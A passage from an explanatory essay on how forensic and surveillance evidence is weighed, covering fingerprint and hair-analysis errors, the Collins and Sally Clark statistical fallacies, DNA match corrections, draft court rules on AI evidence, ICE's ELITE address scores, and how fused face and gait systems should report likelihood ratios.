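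The FBI made its best-known fingerprint error under such conditions. After bombs killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a print from a bag of detonators. The FBI searched a database of tens of millions of people, and the software returned 20 candidates. An examiner decided that the print belonged to the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and the head of the unit agreed, and a court-appointed outside expert later did too.

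All four were wrong. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, published by the US Justice Department's inspector general in 2006, found that Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the one from Madrid, with as many as ten points in common. A search of a huge database is likely to find such near-copies, just as a face search finds lookalikes. After seeing the similarities, the examiners began to read further details of Mayfield's print into the blurred one from Madrid. The second examiner also knew that a respected colleague had already made the identification. A panel of experts convened by the FBI concluded that nobody had expected the later examiners to disagree.

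Contrary evidence had little effect at first. Spanish police told the FBI in April that the print was not Mayfield's, but the FBI's examiners stood by their conclusion. Investigators found no record that Mayfield had travelled abroad, and told a court that he might have travelled under a false name. The FBI arrested him in May and released him two weeks later, after Spanish police identified the print as belonging to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian man. The inspector general found that the examiners did not know Mayfield was a Muslim when they first identified him, but that his religion may have contributed to their later reluctance to reconsider.

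Blind verification, in which the second examiner isn't told the first result, would have solved only part of this problem. The second examiner would still have been comparing the Madrid print with one that software had picked from tens of millions because it was similar. A witness who had seen the bomber would have been a much better check, because a false fingerprint match gives no reason to expect that the two men's faces will be alike. Fitzgerald makes this point by showing photographs of both men.

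### The Kabul drone strike

Confirmation bias can also affect a series of observations by the same team. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone strike in the city killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Intelligence reports had warned of another attack, this one involving a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts saw such a car near a building they associated with Islamic State and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

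He made several stops that day, gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers into the car. The analysts took the containers for explosives, but a *New York Times* investigation concluded that they had water in them. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that confirmation bias, errors in execution and poor communication had led to it. He found no violation of the law. He also found that the video showed signs of a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, which he thought were easy to miss.

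An aid worker is about as likely as an attacker to load containers into a car, so the likelihood ratio of this observation is close to 1. Ten such observations together are still weak evidence. But if an analyst who already suspects the driver judges each one to be twice as likely for an attacker, the combined likelihood ratio is over 1,000. The analysts were following the car partly because it was a white Corolla, so its colour and model could not count as new evidence. The team made many observations over eight hours, but the suspicion that started the watch influenced how they interpreted all of them.

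### Following a lead with independent evidence

A face search is still useful. If a search of ten million people finds the right one 20% of the time, it raises the chance that the person it picks is the culprit from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5, which no witness could do. Fitzgerald's talk begins with a man whom face recognition helped convict of offences involving images of child abuse.

Software may also be better than witnesses at comparing faces. In *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024) showed 237 people six videos of real crimes and tested them with six-person lineups. A freely available face recognition program, given a frame from each video, distinguished culprits from innocent suspects better than the people did. In lineups without the culprit, the researchers substituted a similar-looking innocent person,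 which made the test harder. But the study used only six videos, and choosing among six faces is far easier than searching millions.

The result supports using software to find suspects, as Kleider-Offutt and colleagues suggest, provided the next check is independent. Suppose again that the search is right 20% of the time. A pick from a lineup raises the chance that the suspect is the culprit to 30%. If police instead find evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 that does not depend on the suspect's looks, such as a record that his phone was at the scene, the chance rises to 96%.

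Records of this kind can also clear people. An innocent man who looks like the culprit is just as likely as one who doesn't to have made a card payment in another state at the time of the crime. Banks, phone companies and plate readers also create their records before anyone suspects him, so suspicion can't influence them. Dillon's plate records are an example. Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police arrested in 2019 after a false match, had a verifiable alibi miles from the crime, according to the ACLU. In Richard Jones's case, investigators found that his lookalike, Amos, had once lived at an address connected with the robbery, which was much better evidence against Amos than his face.

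A witness can also provide independent evidence if police ask about details the search did not use, such as height, accent, a tattoo or a pregnancy. A match on these would add nearly its full weight to a face match, and a clear mismatch could rule the suspect out.

A reported match is weaker evidence if police don't also report the searches that fail. Garvie's *Face Recognition Technology* describes the New Jersey case of Francisco Arteaga, in which a state agency's face search found no match and the New York police then reported a "possible match". Suppose that a search returns a possible match 70% of the time when it should and 30% of the time when it shouldn't, a ratio of about 2.3. If police try three such agencies, whose errors are independent, and mention only that they obtained a match, they can report one 97% of the time when they should and 66% of the time when they shouldn't, a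 ratio of about 1.5. Someone who hears of only one search cannot know that the other two took place.

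## What expert witnesses have told courts about a match

Juries often learn how strong a match is from an expert witness. In two famous trials, one in California and one in England, an expert helped give the jury a number calculated by multiplying probabilities that had not been shown to be independent. In both trials, the number also made it easy for jurors to commit the prosecutor's fallacy, a separate mistake.

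### Six guesses in Los Angeles

On 18 June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with fairly light hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, a married couple with a yellow Lincoln. Neither witness could firmly identify Janet, and Brooks had never seen the driver.

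The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, then supplied six frequencies himself:

| Characteristic | Prosecutor's figure |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

The product of these probabilities is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and said the real chance was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants.

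Malcolm appealed, and California's Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1968. Sullivan (1968), in *People v. Collins*, wrote for the majority that the prosecution had offered no evidence for any of the six frequencies. The instructor had admitted that he couldn't say how common yellow cars were. Because the six frequencies were multiplied together, the product would be wrong by a factor of 64 if each characteristic were twice as common as the prosecutor guessed.

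No one had shown that the characteristics were independent, either. Most men with beards also have moustaches. If they all do, a beard and a moustache together are as common as a beard alone, so the moustache's figure should be dropped and 1 in 12 million becomes 1 in 3 million. Time's *Trial by Mathematics*, a report on the ruling, mentions a second overlap. A Black man and a white woman are an interracial couple by definition, so the last figure partly repeats others on the list. Multiplying dependent traits can overstate or understate how rare a combination is, though Sullivan wrote that it would "inevitably" exaggerate the result. Both of these overlaps do exaggerate the rarity.

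Even if the figure of 1 in 12 million were correct, the prosecution would still have committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The figure is the share of couples who fit the description, but the prosecution presented it as the chance that the defendants were innocent. The table shows the chance that a couple who fit the description are guilty, assuming the witnesses were right and every couple in the area was equally likely to have committed the robbery.

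| Couples in the area | If 1 in 12 million fit | If 1 in 3 million fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 92% | 75% |
| 3 million | 80% | 50% |
| 12 million | 50% | 20% |

The two columns differ because of the independence error. The fallacy is why the prosecutor claimed near-certainty rather than any of these figures.

Sullivan made a similar point in an appendix. With 12 million couples and at least one that fits, the chance that a second one also fits is over 40%. That figure depends heavily on the number of couples, which the court admitted nobody could determine. With 3 million, the same formula gives 12%.

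These calculations leave out the other evidence. The day after the robbery, Malcolm paid $35 in traffic fines, about the amount in the stolen purse, and the couple gave conflicting accounts of where the money came from. The calculations also leave out the chance that a witness was mistaken or that the driver's beard was false, which the court thought no formula could measure. The court considered this a close case whose outcome might have depended on the number, though it did not ban mathematics from trials.

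### One in 73 million

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her baby sons Christopher and Harry, who had died at 11 and 8 weeks old. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), in which a baby dies and doctors find no cause. According to a study that was about to appear, the risk of one such death was 1 in 8,543 in a family without certain risk factors, such as a smoker in the household. For two deaths, Meadow multiplied:

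1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million

He compared this to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National and winning four years running. Like the multiplication, the comparison assumes that the events are independent. One year's race has little effect on the next, but two babies in a family share a home and many of their genes, and the shared home or genes may have caused both deaths. The study included a warning that its figures did not account for other factors that run in families. The jury saw its table without that warning, although one of the study's editors testified that squaring the figure was an oversimplification.

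The chance of two cot deaths in the same family would be about 1 in 7.3 million, rather than 1 in 73 million, if one death made another ten times as likely. Kay (2003) points out in *R v Clark*, the judgment on Clark's second appeal, that Britain had a programme to support parents after a cot death. If the 1 in 73 million figure were right, the programme would be guarding against a risk too small to matter.

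As in *Collins*, even a correct figure would not have been the chance of innocence. Two murders in one family are also very rare, and the jury needed to know which of the two rare explanations was more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 7.3 million families lose two babies to cot death and 1 in 73 million lose two to murder. Before any medical evidence, the odds are then 10 to 1 that a family with two such deaths is innocent. Meadow's multiplication, which put the chance of two cot deaths at 1 in 73 million, would make the odds even. Mistaking that figure for the chance of innocence, which is the prosecutor's fallacy, would make guilt seem nearly certain.

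Kay also pointed out that the jury had to give a separate verdict on each death, so if it decided that one was not a cot death, the relevant figure for the other was 1 in 8,543, not 1 in 73 million.

Cuellar uses the case to illustrate the prosecutor's fallacy and describes it as having no other evidence against Clark, but the prosecution relied mainly on medical findings. It also listed seven similarities between the deaths. Kay dismissed four, including the babies' similar ages and their mother being alone with them, because they are ordinary features of family life and so had likelihood ratios close to 1. Kay gave little weight to a fifth, that both babies had recently fed.

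The remaining evidence was signs of earlier abuse and of recent injury. For both babies, this evidence depended on the same pathologist, Alan Williams, who had first attributed Christopher's death to an infection and changed his mind after Harry died. The findings on the two bodies were therefore not independent, since any weakness in Williams's methods or judgement could have affected both.

The Court of Appeal rejected Clark's first appeal in 2000. It accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure was "no help" in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but considered the rest of the case overwhelming. The court quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because Williams had not disclosed test results that pointed to a possible natural cause of Harry's death. The judges heard only brief argument about the statistics. They thought the figure was very likely a gross overstatement and would "in all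 probability" have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

### Hair comparisons without data

Testimony can overstate a match without giving any number. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and told juries whether they looked alike. In April 2015 the FBI, the US Justice Department and two organisations that work for defendants published the first results of a review of such testimony from before 2000. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that at least 90% of the trial transcripts contained erroneous statements. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports.

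According to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, the FBI had reviewed about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases by March 2015. In 268 of the reviewed cases, an examiner had testified against the defendant at trial, and in 257 of those (96%) the jury heard erroneous statements. At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases.

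Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) describes the kinds of testimony that counted as errors. Some examiners said or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Others gave a probability for the match, or cited the number of hairs they had examined in their careers as a reason to trust it. ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000* explains that research had not established how often different people's hair looks the same under a microscope, so none of these claims had a basis. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio without that frequency.

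Some hair experts also used the product rule. At Jimmy Ray Bromgard's trial for rape in Montana in 1987, a state laboratory examiner gave a 1 in 100 chance of a coincidental match for head hair and the same for pubic hair, then multiplied them to get 1 in 10,000. He had no data for either figure, and the colours of a person's head hair and body hair are often related. DNA evidence cleared Bromgard in 2002.

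The review counted overstated testimony, not false matches or wrongful convictions, and many of the hairs may well have come from the defendants. A 2002 study is a better guide to false matches. FBI researchers used DNA to check 80 hair comparisons that examiners had called a match, and in 9 of them (11%) the hairs came from different people. That figure also depends on how often the police already had the right person, so it is not a false match rate. But it is far too high for an examiner to claim that a match excludes everyone else.

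### The demand for measured error rates

Many forensic experts used to defend their accuracy by citing their experience. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, quote one who told a court that his error rate was zero because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. Those convictions could not confirm his accuracy, since his testimony had helped produce them.

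In 2009 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found serious weaknesses in how forensic scientists validated and reported their methods. In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists that advised President Obama, published a report on methods that compare patterns, such as fingerprints and marks on bullets. PCAST argued that experience cannot establish the accuracy of a method that depends on an examiner's judgement. It said that researchers have to test many examiners on samples of known origin, and that courts should hear how often the examiners are wrong.

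For fingerprints, PCAST found two suitable studies. In the larger one, by the FBI, examiners made 6 false identifications in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 600. Allowing for chance, PCAST thought the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306, and as high as 1 in 18 in the other study. If examiners make a false identification in 1 of every 600 such comparisons, an identification has a likelihood ratio of at most about 600, however rare the pattern on the finger is. The FBI's false identification of Brandon Mayfield had already shown that such errors occur in real cases.

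The Justice Department rejected PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said in 2016 that the existing legal standards rested on sound science. In a January 2021 statement, the department argued that several kinds of study can show a method is valid, and that an error rate from one study does not apply to every laboratory and examiner.

The department is right that error rates vary. A rate measured with clear prints may be much too low for smudged ones, just as a false match rate for passport photographs is too low for distant video. But this is a reason to measure error rates under more conditions, because jurors who hear no error rate may assume it is close to zero.

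Juries have heard gait evidence with even less support. In *R v Otway* (2011), England's Court of Appeal upheld a murder conviction after a trial in which a podiatrist compared the defendant's walk with that of a man on CCTV. In a 2017 guide for judges, the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh called the scientific support for such comparisons extremely limited and said that no credible database showed how common particular gait features are. An expert can therefore describe a similarity between two walks but has little basis for giving its likelihood ratio. If a face comparison uses the same footage, it is even harder to work out how much the gait comparison adds.

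### How DNA experts corrected the multiplication

In 2008, forty years after it decided *Collins*, the California Supreme Court approved multiplying probabilities for DNA matches. It found that this method, the product rule, "has gained general acceptance in the relevant scientific community," according to Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*. By then geneticists had replaced guesses with measurements and corrected for the most important kind of dependence between unrelated people.

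A DNA profile records which variants, or *alleles*, a person has at a number of places in the genome, called *loci*. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, and a person whose two alleles are the same is *homozygous* at that locus. If allele A makes up a tenth of the alleles at its locus in a population, the product rule gives a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance that a random person is homozygous for A. Laboratories measure these frequencies by testing samples of the population. They also chose loci that mostly lie on different chromosomes or far apart on the same one, so that parents pass them on nearly independently.

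In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl objected that people do not choose partners at random from the whole population. An allele that is rare nationally may be common in a community whose members mostly marry one another. If a suspect has two copies of an allele, it may well be common in his community, which makes it more likely that another member also has two copies.

David Balding and Richard Nichols published a correction for this in 1994. Their formula uses a number called θ (theta), which is roughly the chance that two alleles from the same community are copies of one ancestor's allele. For a homozygous locus, where p is the allele's frequency in the whole population, the chance that another member of the suspect's community has the same two alleles is

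[2θ + (1 − θ)p] × [3θ + (1 − θ)p] ÷ [(1 + θ) × (1 + 2θ)]

Suppose that p is 0.1 and θ is 0.03, a value that a US National Research Council report recommended in 1996 for small, isolated communities. (It recommended 0.01 for most others.) The suspect's two copies of A raise the chance that the other person's first allele is also A from 0.1 to

(0.06 + 0.097) ÷ 1.03 = 0.152

If it is, there are now three known copies, and the chance for the second allele rises to

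(0.09 + 0.097) ÷ 1.06 = 0.176

The correction raises the product from 0.01 to 0.027, so the likelihood ratio for this locus falls from 100 to about 37. If θ is 0, the formula reduces to p², the ordinary product rule.

Analysts still multiply across loci, but they multiply corrected values. With ten loci like this one, the correction makes a coincidental match about 20,000 times as likely. The chance is still only about 1 in 5 quadrillion, which explains why DNA evidence survived an objection that would have ruined weaker evidence. (Real profiles usually include many loci with two different alleles, where the correction is often smaller.)

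The correction does not cover close relatives or laboratory mistakes. A full brother of the suspect has a (1 + p)² ÷ 4, or 30%, chance of sharing the suspect's two alleles at this locus, and about a 1 in 156,000 chance of matching him at all ten loci. If a laboratory swapped samples in a way that produced a false match once in 10,000 cases, the likelihood ratio could not exceed about 10,000, however rare the profile.

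Searching a database also makes a coincidental match more likely. In the 2008 case, the match came from searching about 184,000 profiles. If a partial profile has a match probability of 1 in a million, a search that size has about a 17% chance of finding a coincidental match when the right person isn't in the database. With a match probability of 1 in 5 quadrillion, the size of the database hardly matters.

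Analysts can also use large databases to test the model by comparing every profile with every other. In 2005 such a comparison of about 65,000 profiles in Arizona found 122 pairs that agreed at nine of 13 loci. Some matches of this kind are expected by chance, because the database contained about 2.1 billion pairs and there are 715 ways to choose nine loci out of 13. Whether 122 is more than the model predicts depends on how many relatives were in the database.

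Correcting the product rule for DNA therefore took measured frequencies, a model of dependence and tests on samples of known origin. The signals in a surveillance system meet these requirements only in part:

| Evidence | How often strangers match | Dependence on the other evidence | Tests on known samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA loci | Measured in population samples | Known from genetics, with θ for shared ancestry | Extensive |
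| Face | Measured well for good photographs, less well for distant video | Poorly known for high scores from the same clip as gait | Extensive for photographs |
| Gait | Measured in much smaller collections | Poorly known for high scores from the same clip as a face | Fewer, with very uneven results |
| Voice | Measured mostly on clearer recordings than surveillance may provide | Near zero with face in small tests, but higher for relatives | Many for voice alone |
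| Phone records | No general figure, because it depends on who uses the phone | Strong if relatives share a phone | Very few in public |

Dependence is the hardest of the three for these systems. In DNA evidence it comes mainly from ancestry, which affects every locus similarly, so one number can describe it. Face and gait scores can depend on each other because of blur, a swapped track or a family resemblance, and the mix of causes varies by camera and place. A correction measured at one site may therefore be wrong at another.

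### What experts may say now

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be based on a reliable method that the expert has reliably applied to the case. Since it was amended in December 2023, the rule has also stated that whoever offers the testimony must show the judge that it more likely than not meets these requirements. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury. The official note to the amendment advises judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, and forensic experts not to claim complete certainty if their method is subjective.

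The Justice Department has changed its examiners' language too. Under rules it began issuing in 2018, a fingerprint examiner may still report a "source identification" but may not claim to have excluded everyone else in the world, claim an error rate of zero, or cite the number of past examinations as proof of accuracy. This rules out much of what the hair examiners told juries. Jurors still can't tell from the word "identification" how strong the evidence is, and many European laboratories prefer to report a likelihood ratio.

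Prosecutors' guidance in England and Wales lists a technique's known or potential error rate among the factors that courts consider, according to *Honey authenticity* (Walker, Cowen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on reporting food fraud. Experts must also explain how safe their conclusions are.

Rule 702 may not apply if no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of a witness who presents a face recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. To close this gap, the advisory committee drafted Rule 707, which would hold AI output to the same standard as an expert's opinion. Some commentators thought the rule was premature, while others, including the ACLU, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

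The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Judges would consider whether anyone had tested the system under conditions like those of the case and whether people independent of its developer had evaluated it.

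Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a higher committee sent the draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculates that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

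Neither Rule 702 nor the draft specifically addresses whether a system has counted overlapping evidence twice. A vendor could cite a fused system's low error rate at one threshold even if the likelihood ratios it reported were a thousand times too high. A judge could still exclude those ratios as unreliable, but only if someone in the courtroom knew to ask how the system had combined its signals.

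## How to report the strength of combined evidence

A system could report how it combined its signals without waiting for someone in a courtroom to ask. Take the earlier candidate who scores 2.5 on each of four signals, where the correct combined likelihood ratio is 121 but the product rule gives 160,000. Even if the software calculates the ratio correctly, it can display the result in several ways, and each requires the reader to know something else:

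| Format | Result for this candidate | What the reader also needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare match | "Match" | The threshold and both error rates | Weak and strong matches look the same |
| Similarity percentage | "91% similar", on the vendor's own scale | How often genuine and impostor pairs get this score | It looks like a 91% chance of being right |
| Posterior probability | 1.2% | The prior odds and the evidence behind them | The reader may count that evidence again |
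| Likelihood ratio | 121 | The two hypotheses and the prior odds | It looks like odds of 121 to 1 that he is the right man |
| Verbal scale | "Moderately strong support" | The range of ratios for each phrase | Readers give the phrase their own meaning |

The posterior probability comes closest to what an operator wants to know, but someone has to choose the prior odds. The 1.2% is based on prior odds of 1 to 10,000. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the same evidence gives 55%. The operator also has to know what evidence the prior odds already reflect, to avoid counting it twice.

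A verbal scale replaces ranges of likelihood ratios with phrases. In a research review, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give an example based on guidance from ENFSI, the European network of forensic institutes. Ratios from 100 to 1,000 are "moderately strong support", those up to 10,000 are "strong" and those up to a million are "very strong". The product rule's thousandfold error would therefore change the wording only from "moderately strong" to "very strong". Other scales use the same words differently. One that statisticians use calls a ratio of just 30 "very strong evidence", according to Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*

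Aggadi, Moreton and Busey found that face examiners tend to choose phrases that are too strong. In one NIST test, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs of faces. They gave the top answer, "strong support" for the same person, in 158 of 684 judgements of genuine pairs and 4 of 456 judgements of impostor pairs. Those counts give the answer a likelihood ratio of about 26, while "strong support" implies at least 1,000 on the ENFSI-based scale. With only four errors, the true ratio could plausibly be from 10 to 100, still far below 1,000. The tests included deliberately difficult pairs, and Aggadi and colleagues calculated ratios of up to 506 in another test, so easier cases may justify stronger language.

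### How people interpret the numbers

To find out how people use a likelihood ratio, researchers ask them for their odds before and after they hear it. Dividing the second answer by the first gives the ratio they effectively used. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that people nearly always used a much weaker ratio than the expert stated. When the expert said 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10.

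People also barely distinguish one high ratio from another. In an experiment with five ratios, participants responded about equally to 5 and 55, and about equally to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people have only two levels of response, with the change somewhere between 100 and 450. A fingerprint study described in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) found no significant difference in jurors' responses to ratios from 10 to 100,000. Correcting a fused ratio from 550,000 to 550 might therefore not affect a juror's response, even though it would greatly change the result for an analyst who multiplies the ratio by prior odds.

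Some public defenders interviewed for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) described the opposite problem, saying that jurors mistake large likelihood ratios for certainty. Both accounts could be right, because a low median can hide a minority who give the evidence too much weight. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert who gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. The table leaves out answers from people who started with even odds, because correct reasoning and the prosecutor's fallacy then give the same answer.

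| | Used the ratio correctly | Answered as if committing the prosecutor's fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert did not explain likelihood ratios | 2 of 272 (0.7%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |
| Expert explained them | 7 of 232 (3%) | 31 of 232 (13%) |

Thompson and colleagues did not consider this convincing evidence that the explanation helped.

A low effective ratio can come from distrust of the testimony rather than a misunderstanding. Participants in that experiment gave the ratio more weight if they had a higher opinion of the testimony. A juror who hears that a shoeprint has a ratio of a million may reasonably suspect that examiners make mistakes more often than once in a million cases.

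Verbal descriptions cause a different error. In one experiment that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, 64% of participants treated "weak or limited support" for guilt as evidence of innocence. The share fell to 32% when participants saw the whole verbal scale, and to 13% when they saw a number instead. Stating a number as a frequency can also help. *Demonstrative Evidence* describes a study in which people had to work out how many members of a population of 500,000 would share a DNA profile. Of those who saw a frequency, 60.7% were right, compared with 42.1% of those who saw a probability.

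Professionals make some of the same mistakes. When researchers showed people statements from real trials that contained the prosecutor's fallacy, criminal justice professionals accepted them as correct 15% of the time, forensic science students 32% and forensic medicine students 69%. Format may matter less when people read a whole expert report. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, cites an experiment in which format made no significant difference, although other studies found an effect. Morrison and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which format is best.

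### ELITE's address scores

ELITE is an app that the software company Palantir made for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It maps people ICE may want to deport and displays a file on each one, including an "address confidence score". Cox (2026), in *USA*, reports that the app's user guide gives examples of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100, and that the score depends on the source and age of the address data. Sources include the US health department, the citizenship agency and CLEAR, which may be a commercial database of that name.

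People have interpreted the score in different ways. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) describes it as a measure of how accurate the information on a target is. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes it as the likelihood that the person is currently at the address. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes an ICE official's testimony about a pin on the map where "the likelihood of them actually living there is like 10 percent".

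To interpret a score of 98.95, an officer would have to know what it measures. It could refer to whether the person lives at the address, is there today, or once gave it to an official, or to whether software copied the address correctly from a document. *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, states that ELITE uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records. A model can copy an address correctly even if the record is ten years out of date.

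The officer would also need to know how often such addresses are right. If the score is a calibrated probability, about 99 of every 100 people with scores near 99 should live where the app places them. Confirming a figure of 98.95% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 4 million checked addresses, so the two decimal places probably come from a formula rather than measurement. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the public still had no information about ELITE's accuracy or its precise data sources.

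Sources can also share errors. If a data broker copied an address from a government file, finding it in both places is no stronger evidence than finding it once. The published descriptions of the score don't specify whether agreement between sources raises it. ICE also uses the map to find areas where many targets seem to live. If 100 addresses in one area each have a 77% chance of being right, officers should expect about 77 to be correct. But if all 100 come from one outdated file, nearly all could be wrong.

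DHS says that officers check ELITE's results and that the results are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that this reasoning exempts the app from the stricter risk management rules for "high-impact" AI. A careful check could catch an outdated address, but an officer who doesn't know what 98.95 means can't judge how much checking the address needs.

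### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Even a clearly labelled likelihood ratio raises the question of whether a juror should simply adopt it. Cuellar writes Bayes' rule for courts like this:

juror's posterior odds = expert's likelihood ratio × juror's prior odds

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that Bayesian decision theory doesn't support combining a juror's prior odds with an expert's likelihood ratio. The theory applies to one person, who combines her own prior odds with her own likelihood ratio. An expert's ratio depends on choices that a juror might make differently, such as who else could have left the evidence and which curve best fits the data. In one of their examples, an analyst compares glass from a broken window with fragments found on a suspect. The same measurements give a ratio of 196, 184 or 72, depending on how much the analyst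 smooths the data on other windows.

Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, a reply with the same title, argue that there is no other logical way to measure evidence. Let x be the probability of the evidence if the prosecution is right and y its probability if the defence is right. They assume that the value of the evidence depends only on these two numbers, so it is some function f(x, y). Now add an irrelevant fact with probability θ, such as a coin landing heads. The two probabilities become θx and θy, but an irrelevant fact can't change the value of the evidence. Therefore

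f(x, y) = f(θx, θy)

for every θ, which is possible only if f depends on x ÷ y, the likelihood ratio.

The proof is a good reason to measure evidence with a ratio, but it doesn't show that a juror should use the *expert's* x and y, which is the step Lund and Iyer dispute.

Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, suggest that a juror treat the expert's number as a new piece of evidence. She would ask how often this expert reports such a number when two samples share a source, and how often when they don't. Experts should therefore disclose how their method performed on samples of known origin. In a worked example, a juror without such results has little reason to change her mind, even if the expert reports an extreme ratio.

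This approach works well for fused scores. Suppose software using the product rule prints 160,000 for the candidate with four signals. In the bell-curve model, it prints that number 121 times as often for the right person as for a stranger. A reader with enough test results could therefore find the correct ratio without knowing the correlation or how the software works. A laboratory that calibrated the software on the same tests would also report 121. In practice, good test data should bring the two sides close to agreement, as long as the juror accepts that the test cases resemble the case in court.

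A related dispute is whether a likelihood ratio should come with an error range. Some Bayesians consider an error range nonsensical because the ratio already reflects the expert's uncertainty. Suppose an expert thinks the correlation between the four signals is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Averaging the probabilities over these possibilities gives a single ratio of about 116 for the candidate's total score. But the ratio is 234 if the correlation is 0.4 and 73 if it is 0.6.

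Lund and Iyer want experts to show how the ratio varies across all the models that fit the data reasonably well. A report can easily include both this range and a single number. The single number is for use in Bayes' rule, and the range shows how much the ratio depends on the expert's assumptions. Here the range makes little practical difference, because with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 the chance of having the right man is between 0.7% and 2.3%, far below the product rule's 94%.

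### A clearer report on the four signals

Suppose the four signals are two face programs, a gait program and a body shape program, all applied to one clip, and the screen shows "MATCH CONFIRMED: 94%. 4 of 4 signals agree." A better report would include the following. (The clip, the limits and the test counts are invented, but the counts fit the bell-curve model.)

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses compared | The man in the clip is X, or he is another man from the region who is unrelated to X |
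| Strength of each signal alone | A likelihood ratio of about 20 for each of the four |
| Shared sources | All four signals come from the same eight-second clip and the same track |
| Dependence | Strangers' scores have a correlation of about 0.5, and the combined ratio allows for this |
| Combined strength | A likelihood ratio of about 121, or 73 to 234 if the correlation is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
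| Test data | On similar clips, 206 of 2,000 genuine pairs and 882 of 1 million impostor pairs had a total score within half a point of this one |
| Chance that he is X | 55% if the prior odds are 1 to 100, 1.2% if they are 1 to 10,000, and 0.01% if they are 1 to 1 million |
| Not covered | Relatives of X, and tracks that switch from one person to another |
| No answer if | The face is less than 15 pixels wide, the camera is more than 500 metres away, or the tracker may have confused two people |

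A reader can check the main figure of 121 against the test counts, which give a similar ratio of 0.103 ÷ 0.000882, or about 117. Listing the signals separately also makes double counting easier to spot, because anyone can multiply four ratios of 20 and ask why the reported total is so much lower. If the operator later learns that the tracker swapped two men, they can see from the report that none of the four signals can be trusted.

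The software also needs a way to report that it has no result, which is different from reporting a likelihood ratio of 1. It should do this when the clip is unlike anything in the tests, because it then has no basis for any ratio, including 1.

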